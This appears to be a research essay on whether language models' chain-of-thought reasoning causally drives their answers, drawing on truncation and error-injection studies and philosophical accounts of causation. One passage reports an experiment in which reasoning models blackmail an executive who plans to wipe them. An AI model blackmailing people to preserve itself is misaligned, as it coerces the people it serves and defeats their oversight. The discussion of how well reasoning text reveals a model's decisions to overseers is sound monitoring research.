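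**A check that confirms a model's answer might have changed that answer instead.** Boppana and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal states. On one question about Python 3, a probe was 90% confident that DeepSeek-R1 would choose an answer that was correct only for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

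If the question had been about Python 2, the same check would have confirmed the answer, and early answering would have counted the check as post-hoc, even though the answer depended on what the check found. The test only compares the model's answer after its full reasoning with its answer when the ending is cut off. To find out whether an answer was inevitable, researchers would also need to know what the model would have answered after other endings it might have written. They could estimate this by cutting the reasoning at one point and having the model finish it many times.

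Some checks in the reasoning probably could not have changed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the confidence of the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at or above 90% throughout. The model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often in these responses as in the others. Much of the reasoning in the high-confidence responses may be post-hoc.

### Models that can answer unaided

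Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often each model gave the same answer with its complete reasoning as with none. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They took this as a sign that larger, more capable models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some families, but they doubt that the score measures faithfulness. One problem is that weak models often favour a particular letter. A model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so it will look unfaithful even if it is only bad at the task.

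Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the unfaithfulness score by the rate at which a model, answering without reasoning, chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score rose with accuracy, and a linear fit explained 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction.

Arithmetic explains part of the connection. If a model's accuracy is a without reasoning and b with reasoning, it must answer at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the questions correctly both times. Each multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so the model's answers to those questions are the same with and without reasoning. For ARC Easy, this fraction is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, so removing all the reasoning could change at most 8% of the answers, however the model used the text. For AQuA, a + b is less than 1, so accuracy sets no such limit.

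A defender of the test could rightly reply that a model which can answer unaided doesn't need its reasoning, but the model can still use it. Similarly, you might know a friend's phone number by heart and still read it off a card. If someone took the card away, you would dial the same number, but that wouldn't show that you had ignored the card before. Philosophers treat such cases as overdetermination, in which two causes both operate and either would have been enough, or as preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent.

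### Difficulty and position in the chain

Recent experiments support the idea that models depend more on written reasoning when a task is hard for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) introduced an error into one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue writing. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

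The altered reasoning led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a harder collection. The model's accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. The task mattered much more than the kind of error. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems, while errors in words did so in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K.

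Some of these wrong answers may be ordinary failures, since a model that solves a hard problem once may not solve it again after an interruption. But words from the altered step reappeared more often in the continuations that reached wrong answers, which suggests the model was often following the error. Difficulty here is measured by the model's own accuracy, so these results can't separate a hard task from a weak model. They fit the accuracy confound well, because a model that can reach the answer unaided can also recover from a bad step.

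Dependence may also vary along the chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, likewise corrupted one step and deleted the rest, but they then measured the model's confidence instead of letting it continue. Their measure, *normalized logit difference decay* (NLDD), is:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

LD is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that models can be compared. An NLDD of 50 means that the corruption halved the gap, and a negative value means that the corruption widened it.

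On GSM8K, the average NLDD was above 96 for two of the three models tested. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which nevertheless got 99% of the puzzles right. Corrupting and shortening the reasoning made this model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps add little. However, the peaks they list range from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. Two models peaked at the last step on PrOntoQA, so there were no later steps over which the effect could decay.

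The design also makes it hard to compare corruptions at different positions, because an early corruption removes more of the later text, while a late one leaves an error just before the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect at a late step could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer.

### When models commit to an answer

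Cox and colleagues found signs of early commitment in the internal states of small models, and Boppana and colleagues looked for them in much larger ones. They compared their probes and forced answers with a separate language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, while the separate model could predict it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

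For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the separate model's accuracy improved differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

They also stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe's confidence reached a set threshold. With a 95% threshold on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On these questions, most of the later text was evidently unnecessary for getting the right answer, although some of it may still have influenced the answer when present.

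In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had committed to an answer at each reasoning step, using nine models and seven question sets. They used the *logit lens*, which converts states from a network's intermediate layers into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the probability hardly changed during the step, which they interpret as the model continuing to write after it had committed.

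"Committed" is a strong word when other answers can still have a combined probability of 70%, though the agreement figures were similar with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The measure also tracks the *correct* answer, which may not be the one the model eventually gives.

Li and colleagues then cut the reasoning at steps where the model already seemed to have committed to an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step of the same chain, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. But they had chosen the step where the correct answer's probability was highest, so higher accuracy there is largely to be expected. The advantage over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction puzzles and about zero on competition maths and GPQA-Diamond.

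Their other test is more informative because it left the rest of the chain in place. They replaced only the chosen step with text of the same length from a different chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a step elsewhere. The content of the chosen steps seems to have mattered very little. However, a 2-point loss is also small, so these models could usually do without any single step, whether or not they had committed to an answer.

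### The four models under truncation

In the problem about Tom's pens, a model can answer after no reasoning, after the first calculation alone ("3 × 4 = 12"), or after both calculations. The four imaginary models would answer as follows.

| Model | No reasoning | First sum only | Both sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | A guess, or 7 if it can work it out unaided | 7 | 7 |
| Bypasser | 7 | 7 | 7 |
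| Checker | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Style-follower | Possibly 2 | 7 | 7 |

The reader needs only the stated product, so it can answer as soon as it has the first sum. The early answering test would count the second sum as post-hoc, which is reasonable here. With no text, the reader's answer depends on an ability it doesn't use when the text is there. If it can solve the problem without the text, its results will be the same as the bypasser's.

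Without lines of sums to prompt careful work, the style-follower may answer 2. Its results then look like those of a reader that can't solve the problem unaided.

The checker used the text in the original run but recomputes the answer when the text is missing, so truncation can't distinguish it from the bypasser.

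## Redundant causes and what an unchanged answer shows

Like truncation, replacing a correct step with a wrong one doesn't distinguish the checker from the bypasser, because both still answer 7. But researchers sometimes take an unchanged answer to mean that the text did nothing. Jia and Mu altered one step of a model's reasoning, had the model continue, and sorted the results into three groups. In *error propagation*, the model reaches a wrong answer. In *self-correction*, it fixes the error as it writes, and in *bypass*, it reaches the right answer anyway. They write that if the model recovers the right answer, "the written CoT did not causally determine the output".

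This inference relies on what lawyers call the *but-for* test, under which A caused B only if B would not have happened without A. The test works well when an effect has only one possible source, but it fails when another cause would have produced the same effect. A language model often has several ways to reach the same answer, since it can go back to the question, write more reasoning, or find the same information in another step.

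### Rocks and matches

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) credits the philosopher David Lewis with a well-known counterexample to the but-for test, a case of preemption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, even though her rock hit it.

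*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013) gives an example of overdetermination. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. Because the forest would still burn if one match were removed, the but-for test counts neither match as a cause, which leaves the fire with no cause. If both matches had been needed, the test would have counted each as a cause.

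### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern keeps the but-for test but applies it while holding other facts fixed. He starts from a causal model like Pearl's. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, and another value x′ for X, such that φ would not happen if X were x′ and everything in W kept the value it actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where w stands for those actual values.
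3. X contains nothing superfluous. X can combine several events, and without this condition "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could count as a cause of a forest fire.

When W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

Halpern's model of the bottle example includes whose rock hits as well as who throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock in fact missed, so we may hold that fixed. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, which makes her throw a cause.

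No similar argument works for Billy. The bottle shatters whatever he does, and we can't hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, because it hit. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for the facts to hold fixed. It also finds no single but-for cause here, and it identifies Suzy's throw as an actual cause by holding Billy's miss fixed.

The result is different for the arsonists. Removing one match would save the forest only if we also supposed that nobody dropped the other, when in fact somebody did. So neither match is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each one *part of a cause*.

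The original Halpern-Pearl definition is more permissive because it lets us give the variables in W values they never had. We can therefore suppose that the second arsonist stayed at home. The first match then makes the difference, and each match counts as a cause in its own right. To exclude Billy's throw, the definition must also require that φ still happens when X has its actual value and W has its new values, even if we return any of the other variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If Suzy doesn't throw and we set Billy's rock to miss, as it actually did, the bottle stays intact even though Billy threw.

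Even with that condition, the original definition can count something as a cause when it played no part in the outcome. In an example Halpern discusses, A loads a gun for B, who doesn't fire it, and C shoots and kills a prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. Halpern's modified definition doesn't, because B didn't fire and C did.

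One difficulty with the modified definition is that its results depend on which variables the model includes. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from the first match alone, the second alone, or both, each match becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern defends this result because anyone who adds those variables presumably cares how the fire started. However, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports an anomaly in how the Halpern-Pearl theory distinguishes preemption from overdetermination. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful. It is useful for written reasoning because its second condition describes an experiment.

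### Did the model use the text, or could it have?

The checker's original run has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's throws. The text is like Suzy's rock because it supplied the answer, and the recomputation is like Billy's because it was not used but would have produced 7 if the text had been wrong.

The bypasser's original answer came from the question instead.

Removing the backup may not distinguish the two models. Suppose we hide the question's numbers ("Tom has some boxes of pens") but leave the written sums in place. The checker's answer would follow the text, but the bypasser's might too, if it falls back on the text when the question lacks the information it needs. The experiment would then show that the text can determine the bypasser's answer, even though the text, like B's loaded gun, went unused in the original run.

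| Experiment | Checker | Bypasser that can fall back on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original question and text | 7 | 7 |
| Sums changed to give 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Question's numbers hidden | 7 | 7 |
| Sums changed and numbers hidden | 9 | 9 |
| Sums changed, internal route from the question held as it was in the original run | 9 | 7 |

Only the last experiment, which Halpern's second condition calls for, distinguishes the checker from the bypasser. The checker's internal route from the question to the answer was idle in the original run. If we keep it idle, the checker can use only the altered sums, so it answers 9. The bypasser's route was active in the original run, so we keep it active, and the bypasser still answers 7.

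To run this experiment on a real model, researchers have to find the route among the network's internal states, which is hard. Kang and colleagues came fairly close by freezing a model's attention patterns as they were in unedited runs. The model then followed an altered digit much more often. By Halpern's definition, this is some evidence that the model was using the written digits before anyone altered them, although attention patterns are only part of how a network carries information.

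A model might also use both routes, with either one enough to produce 7. Holding the question route active would again leave the answer at 7, so this model would look like the bypasser. To tell them apart, we could shut off the question route while holding the text's internal influence fixed, so that the model can't start using the text as a fallback. If the answer is still 7, the text was already supplying it.

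Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same problem in research on neural network components. Researchers had already found preemption, in which some components take over when others stop working. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of components in a large language model simultaneously overdetermining an effect. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add up, so removing one tends to weaken the result a little. This is another reason to measure the answer's probability after an edit.

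### Is the text just a switch?

One could object that the checker's text only determines how the model gets to 7, not whether it does. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and flipping the switch doesn't seem to cause the arrival.

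With a separate variable for each track, however, Halpern's definition counts flipping the switch as a cause. If we hold fixed that no train used the left-hand track, the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. Halpern avoids this conclusion by adding a condition about what is normal. A train that fails to go down the track the switch is set for is less normal than what actually happened, so we shouldn't rely on that case.

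The same response doesn't work for the checker. It is quite normal for a model to read a wrong sum and carry on without rechecking it, and the reader does this every time. The checker's text also supplies the 12 from which the model subtracts 5, while the switch supplies nothing that the train carries to its destination. Text containing only "I should work this out from the question" would be much more like a switch.

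### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Halpern's definition gives a yes or no for a single occasion. Pearl's *probabilities of causation* give degrees instead. For a possible cause X and an effect Y that are each either true or false, *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines three of them:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that Y would have been false if X had been false, given that both were in fact true.
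- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that Y would have been true if X had been true, given that both were in fact false.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that Y would be true with X and false without it.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, work through an example with the whole numbers from 1 to 400, where X is "divisible by 3" and Y is "divisible by 6". Both are true for 66 numbers, and none of these would be divisible by 6 if it weren't divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 66/66 = 1. Both are false for 267 numbers. If we could make these divisible by 3 without changing anything else about them, the 134 even ones would become divisible by 6, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 134/267, or about 0.50.

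PN is a probabilistic but-for test, so redundant causes create the same problem for it. If X is "the sums are correct" and Y is "the model answers 7", PN is 0 for both the checker and the bypasser.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, show the problem with an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would still have rejected her if she were a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit were good, because it would never have looked at it. PN and PS give her credit score about as much responsibility as her gender, although her credit score played no part. Holding fixed that Alice never failed a credit check correctly identifies her gender as responsible, because a man who hadn't failed one would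 have got the loan.

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded score that averages over different choices of what to hold fixed. It requires a causal model that researchers can run under different interventions. They can run a language model that way, but the score would help little here until someone finds internal variables that correspond to "took the answer from the text" and "recomputed it".

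In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues apply Pearl's probabilities to reasoning steps. They count a whole chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They then go through the steps in order, replace each with an alternative, and have a model write the rest of the chain k times. A second model gives each new chain a score V for whether it holds together and reaches the answer. The estimate for step t is:

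PNS(step t) ≈ 1 − (1/k) × (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ)

If the new chains do well without a step, its score is low and the algorithm drops it. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, one version of the method cut solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, it only cut solutions from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

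The algorithm takes the correct answer as an input, so the higher accuracy isn't an independent test of the shorter chains. The drop in length is still good evidence that many steps are dispensable on easy problems. But a low score doesn't show that a step had no effect on the answer in the original run, because the new chains may reach the answer by another method. Yu and colleagues also require the replacement steps to differ in meaning from the original step and the steps after it. This stops the model from restating what they removed, but each score then also depends on the later steps.

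*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) accounts more fully for redundancy. Its *True-Thinking Score* averages the effect of perturbing a step when the surrounding reasoning is intact and the effect when that reasoning is perturbed too. Suppose perturbing a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first case and from 0.70 to 0.10 in the second. The score is (0.01 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.305, whereas a test of necessity alone would give 0.01.

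Mueller recommends a similar combination for network components, removing them where they are active and activating them where they aren't. Both methods find causes that a but-for test misses. But perturbing the surrounding steps creates a situation that didn't occur in the original run, as hiding the question's numbers does. A step the model ignored can get a high score because it would have been useful if the others had failed.

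### How well models recover from edits

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery in nine reasoning models, using 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. These included adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact and replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from each edited chain, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

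By that standard, the models recovered almost perfectly in most cases. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning. The rates would probably be lower on problems the models found harder, since the researchers kept only problems that every model had solved.

The models' recovery was usually visible in their written reasoning. After most kinds of edit, they wrote phrases of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", much more often than usual, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. When a passage about slavery appeared partway through a number puzzle, one model wrote that its problem was "about a two-digit number" and returned to the puzzle. The exception was an edit that reworded all the reasoning so far, which reduced both expressions of doubt and accuracy.

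These recoveries are poor evidence that written reasoning doesn't matter, because the models got back to the right answer by writing more of it. The edits also changed the reasoning substantially even when the answer stayed the same. For example, inserting the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues had a different model take over after the edit. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever of three models had written the beginning. The weakest model recovered on only 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning. Recovery depended mainly on the ability of the model that continued, so a high rate is better evidence of that ability than of what the original text was doing.

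Models can also recover without writing a correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on GSM8K problems with an error inserted into the reasoning. R1 models left the error in place but still gave the correct answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered by openly backtracking in 42.7% of cases.

The researchers suggest that the R1 models correct the error internally, but they consider two other explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to public test questions. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the models also recovered on newly generated problems. Or the models might ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem again when they write the final answer. Even then, they might ignore the text only when it contains an error, as the checker does.

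### Redundant steps

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for redundancy among the reasoning steps. They used maths problems that five models could solve with written reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it, so the question alone was rarely enough to produce the right answer.

They first removed any step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. Next, they found the shortest opening stretch of reasoning from which the model could answer correctly, and tried deleting its steps one at a time. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was reasonably probable as something the model would write. Without the second condition, "The answer is 21" would count as a complete piece of reasoning.

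When the researchers used the model's internal signals to decide which deletions to try first, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set. The models therefore needed written reasoning but could do without most of the steps. A researcher who deleted one step at a time, putting each back before deleting the next, would find many steps that made no difference and might wrongly conclude that the reasoning as a whole had no effect.

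Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33% of the steps, and deleting them in an order ranked by another language model left 31% to 43%. Since the order affected how many steps survived, some chains probably contain more than one set of steps that is enough on its own. In such a chain, whether a step looks necessary depends on which steps the researcher has already deleted.

### Ideas that come back

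A model can also write a deleted idea again. Macar and colleagues define an idea's *resilience* as the number of times they have to remove it before it stops reappearing. They measured this in the scenario where a model can blackmail an executive who plans to wipe it. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and resampled the text 100 times from each sentence. They sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

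Removing a sentence only once made every kind of sentence seem about equally important, so it couldn't show which ones drove the decision. The kinds differed when the analysis kept only runs in which the removed idea never returned. Planning sentences then had larger effects, though selecting runs this way probably exaggerates them.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the mix of responses. Inserting new sentences in their place also had little effect. This is much better evidence than an unchanged answer after a single deletion, because the researchers removed one important backup, the model's ability to say the same thing later. If the models had been blackmailing the executive because they had written that their survival came first, blackmail should have become less common.

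The prompt remained as another backup, however, because the model could still read there that the company was about to wipe it. A concern for survival could have influenced the decision without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Their test for whether an idea had returned was also rough. It counted a new sentence as different if its similarity to the original was below the median, so it might sometimes have counted a reworded version of the same idea as different.

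A small effect can mislead. In their other experiments, Qwen3-8B judged job applications, and the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time. Writing that sentence hardly changed the probability of a "no", because the earlier reasoning had already made that answer almost certain. But the model may still have copied its final answer from the sentence, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though the bottle was going to break anyway.

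### What an unchanged answer supports

An unchanged answer supports a claim about one edit, one contrast and one model. For Tom's pens, the claim might be that changing the written sums to give 9 instead of 7 doesn't change this model's answer when it can see the question and recompute. That rules out the reader, which would have answered 9, but not the checker, the bypasser or the style-follower. Rewriting the sums as a chatty paragraph instead might have changed the style-follower's answer.

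Editing a step and checking whether the answer changes is enough for some purposes. If an overseer wants to know whether rewriting one step of a plan will stop a bank transfer, the edit tests that directly. It doesn't matter whether the model used the original step if it will make the transfer anyway. But if the overseer wants to know whether the original text showed where the decision came from, they learn much less from the edit.

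An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the text when a model that did use it would often recover the same answer anyway. Let r be the probability of that recovery, and assume that the answer never changes if the model didn't use the text. By Bayes' rule, an unchanged answer then multiplies the odds that the model didn't use the text by 1/r. If the odds start even and r is 0.95, as it might be for a strong model that can keep writing, the probability that the model didn't use the text rises from 50% to only 51%. If r is 0.2, it rises to 83%.

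Repeating the experiment doesn't necessarily help. Because the checker recovers every time, r is 1, and even a thousand unchanged answers would leave the odds the same.

Researchers can lower r by removing the backups. They can choose questions that the model can't answer unaided, as Nikankin and colleagues did, and make it answer immediately after the edit so that it can't recover the original answer by writing more. They also have to change every other step that carries the same information. If the answer's probability then stays the same across many edits, including ones that the model could plausibly have written itself, that is strong evidence that the answer didn't depend on that information in the text. When the model can answer from the question alone, evidence this strong requires an experiment that keeps the model's internal route from question to answer as it was before the edit.

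## Explanatory relevance and the paraphrase test

An experiment can show that a model used its written reasoning without showing which feature of the text mattered. The reader and the style-follower both depend on the text about Tom's pens, but the reader depends on the sums and the style-follower on the layout. People who treat written reasoning as an explanation rely on its meaning, so they need evidence that the meaning affected the answer.

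### The soprano and the glass

The philosopher Fred Dretske described a cause whose meaning makes no difference to its effect. A soprano sings words at a high pitch and shatters a glass. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as saying of the words that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect". The glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume.

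The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) has a similar example, in which someone drops a square paperweight into soft clay. The paperweight's shape explains the shape of the dent, its mass explains the depth, and its colour explains neither. So a property of the cause is relevant to some properties of the effect and not to others. If the reasoning about Tom's pens were in French, the model might answer "sept". The language of the reasoning would explain the language of the answer, while the sums might explain the number.

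The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives a rough test for relevance. If you slip on a banana peel, its slipperiness is relevant because you wouldn't have fallen without it, and its colour is irrelevant because you would have fallen on a peel of any colour. A relevant property must also do more than accompany the property that causes the effect. For example, a fire gives off heat and smoke, and the heat melts a piece of wax nearby. Without the smoke, there would probably have been no fire and the wax wouldn't have melted, but the smoke didn't melt it.

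Reasoning with correct sums often has a tidy layout too. A researcher who compares such reasoning with garbled text can't tell whether the sums or the layout affected the model's answer.

### What makes a step relevant

Philosophers of science had the same trouble with irrelevant facts when they tried to define explanation. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) describes a pattern that many explanations seem to follow: all F are G, x is F, so x is G. His best-known counterexample fits this pattern. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly took his wife's pills, so he avoided pregnancy. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills don't explain why he avoided pregnancy.

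Salmon's remedy was to require statistical relevance. Within a class F, a factor C is relevant to an outcome G only if it changes the outcome's probability:

P(G | F, C) ≠ P(G | F)

Among men, taking the pill doesn't change the probability of pregnancy, so John Jones's pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't get pregnant. Similarly, the bypasser's written "12 − 5 = 7" is irrelevant to its answer about Tom's pens, because for this question it answers 7 with the same probability after any other text. This is so even if it always answers 7 after writing that calculation.

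Salmon's condition excludes the bypasser's text but not the style-follower's, because the style-follower's text does change the probability of its answer. Woodward's *Making Things Happen* sets a stricter requirement, that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had changed. "The model answered 7 because the text gave 12 as the product" is a good explanation for the reader, since it correctly implies that a stated product of 14 would have led to 9. For the style-follower, the same explanation gives the wrong prediction. A better explanation is that the short lines of sums made it calculate carefully, which implies that a chatty paragraph might have led to 2.

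Suppose the bypasser multiplies and subtracts internally, just as its text describes. If we changed the question so that Tom had 4 boxes instead of 3, the method in the text would give 11, and the bypasser would also answer 11. Its text is therefore a good guide to how its answer changes when someone changes the question, but not when someone changes the text.

### Red or scarlet

A relevant feature can be described too narrowly or too broadly. *Proportionality* (2021) presents an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since the second claim leaves out that she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo calls the target's redness more *proportional* to the effect than its being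 scarlet.

*Fifty Shades of Red. Proportionality, Causality, and Philosophy of Life* quotes Woodward's 2021 definition, under which a causal claim is proportional if its variables capture all the ways the effect depends on the cause, without implying any that don't exist.

In a reasoning step, the exact string "3 × 4 = 12" corresponds to scarlet, and the information that Tom starts with 12 pens corresponds to red. If the reader would also answer 7 after reading "three boxes of four make a dozen", the exact string is too specific a description of what mattered to the answer. "The text contained a number" is too general, because the reader gives different answers after reading 12 and 14.

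Yablo also holds that the scarlet colour did *not* cause the peck. According to the philosopher Touborg, it is still an open question whether a cause has to be proportional. Tests of reasoning don't depend on settling that question. Even if the exact string did cause the reader's 7, a researcher who reports only this fact hasn't found out which other strings would have had the same effect.

Franklin-Hall raises a more serious objection about the choice of variables. She argues that interventionist criteria tend to recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so abstract that they are nearly empty. For example, the variable "text of the kind that makes this model answer 7" matches the answer perfectly but explains nothing. Researchers can avoid this by specifying what a step means before they look at its effects. For instance, they can have people who haven't seen the model's answers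 decide which passages mean the same thing.

### Stability and specificity

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses two more features of causal relationships. One is *stability*, which is whether a relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. For a reasoning step, those conditions include the wording of the prompt, the length of the surrounding text and the difficulty of the problem. The checker's dependence on its text is unstable, because its answer follows the text only while the text looks right. Stability matters to an overseer because they will read a model's reasoning under conditions that no researcher has tested.

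*Specificity* is the degree to which different values of the cause lead to different, predictable values of the effect. Each position of a radio's tuning dial brings in a different station, while the power switch only determines whether there is any sound. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses this idea to clarify the distinction in biology between causes that instruct development and causes that permit it. For example, the presence of one protein can set off the development of an entire body part, and biologists say that such a protein merely permits the development.

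The reader's text is instructive in this sense, and the style-follower's is permissive. We can measure the difference with *mutual information*, which is how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose a researcher sets the stated product to each whole number from 6 to 20 equally often and redoes the subtraction to match. The reader gives 15 different answers, so the product and the answer share log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits. In a second experiment, the researcher keeps the arithmetic correct and alternates between short lines and a chatty paragraph.

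| Model | Information from 15 products, same layout | Information from 2 layouts, same sums |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 3.9 bits | 0 bits |
| Bypasser | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Checker | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Style-follower | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The question format limits these scores. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, and a choice between four options at most two. On a yes-or-no question, a detailed argument can't score higher than a simple switch, so specificity is easier to study with open-ended answers.

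### Can an edit change only the meaning?

We can't change the meaning of "Tom has twelve pens" to "Tom has fourteen pens" without changing the words. Words can affect an answer independently of their meaning, so it is fair to ask whether we can intervene on meaning at all.

In 2009 the philosopher Michael Baumgartner made a similar point about mental causes in an argument against interventionism. Many philosophers think that a mental state can't change unless something physical, such as a brain state, changes too. If they are right, whatever changes a mental state also changes the brain, which affects behaviour directly. But Woodward's conditions don't allow an intervention to affect the outcome by a route that avoids the supposed cause. No change to a mental state would meet these conditions, so by interventionism's own standards mental states would never cause behaviour. If we replace mental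 states with meanings and brain states with words, the same argument implies that the meaning of a reasoning step never causes an answer.

This is a version of the exclusion problem. If a physical state is enough to produce some behaviour, the mental state that depends on it seems to contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem extends beyond minds to any property that different physical arrangements can give rise to, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers find this reassuring, since they would sooner reject the argument than conclude that biology studies things with no effects.

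Woodward replied that his conditions were for variables that can change independently of each other. Nobody can raise the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, but heating the gas is still a good way to find out what temperature does. He therefore revised the conditions so that what makes up a supposed cause no longer counts as a rival route to the effect. Under the revised conditions, an edit that changes a step's meaning by changing its words intervenes on both. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he also defends the broader idea that causes can be at a higher level than their effects.

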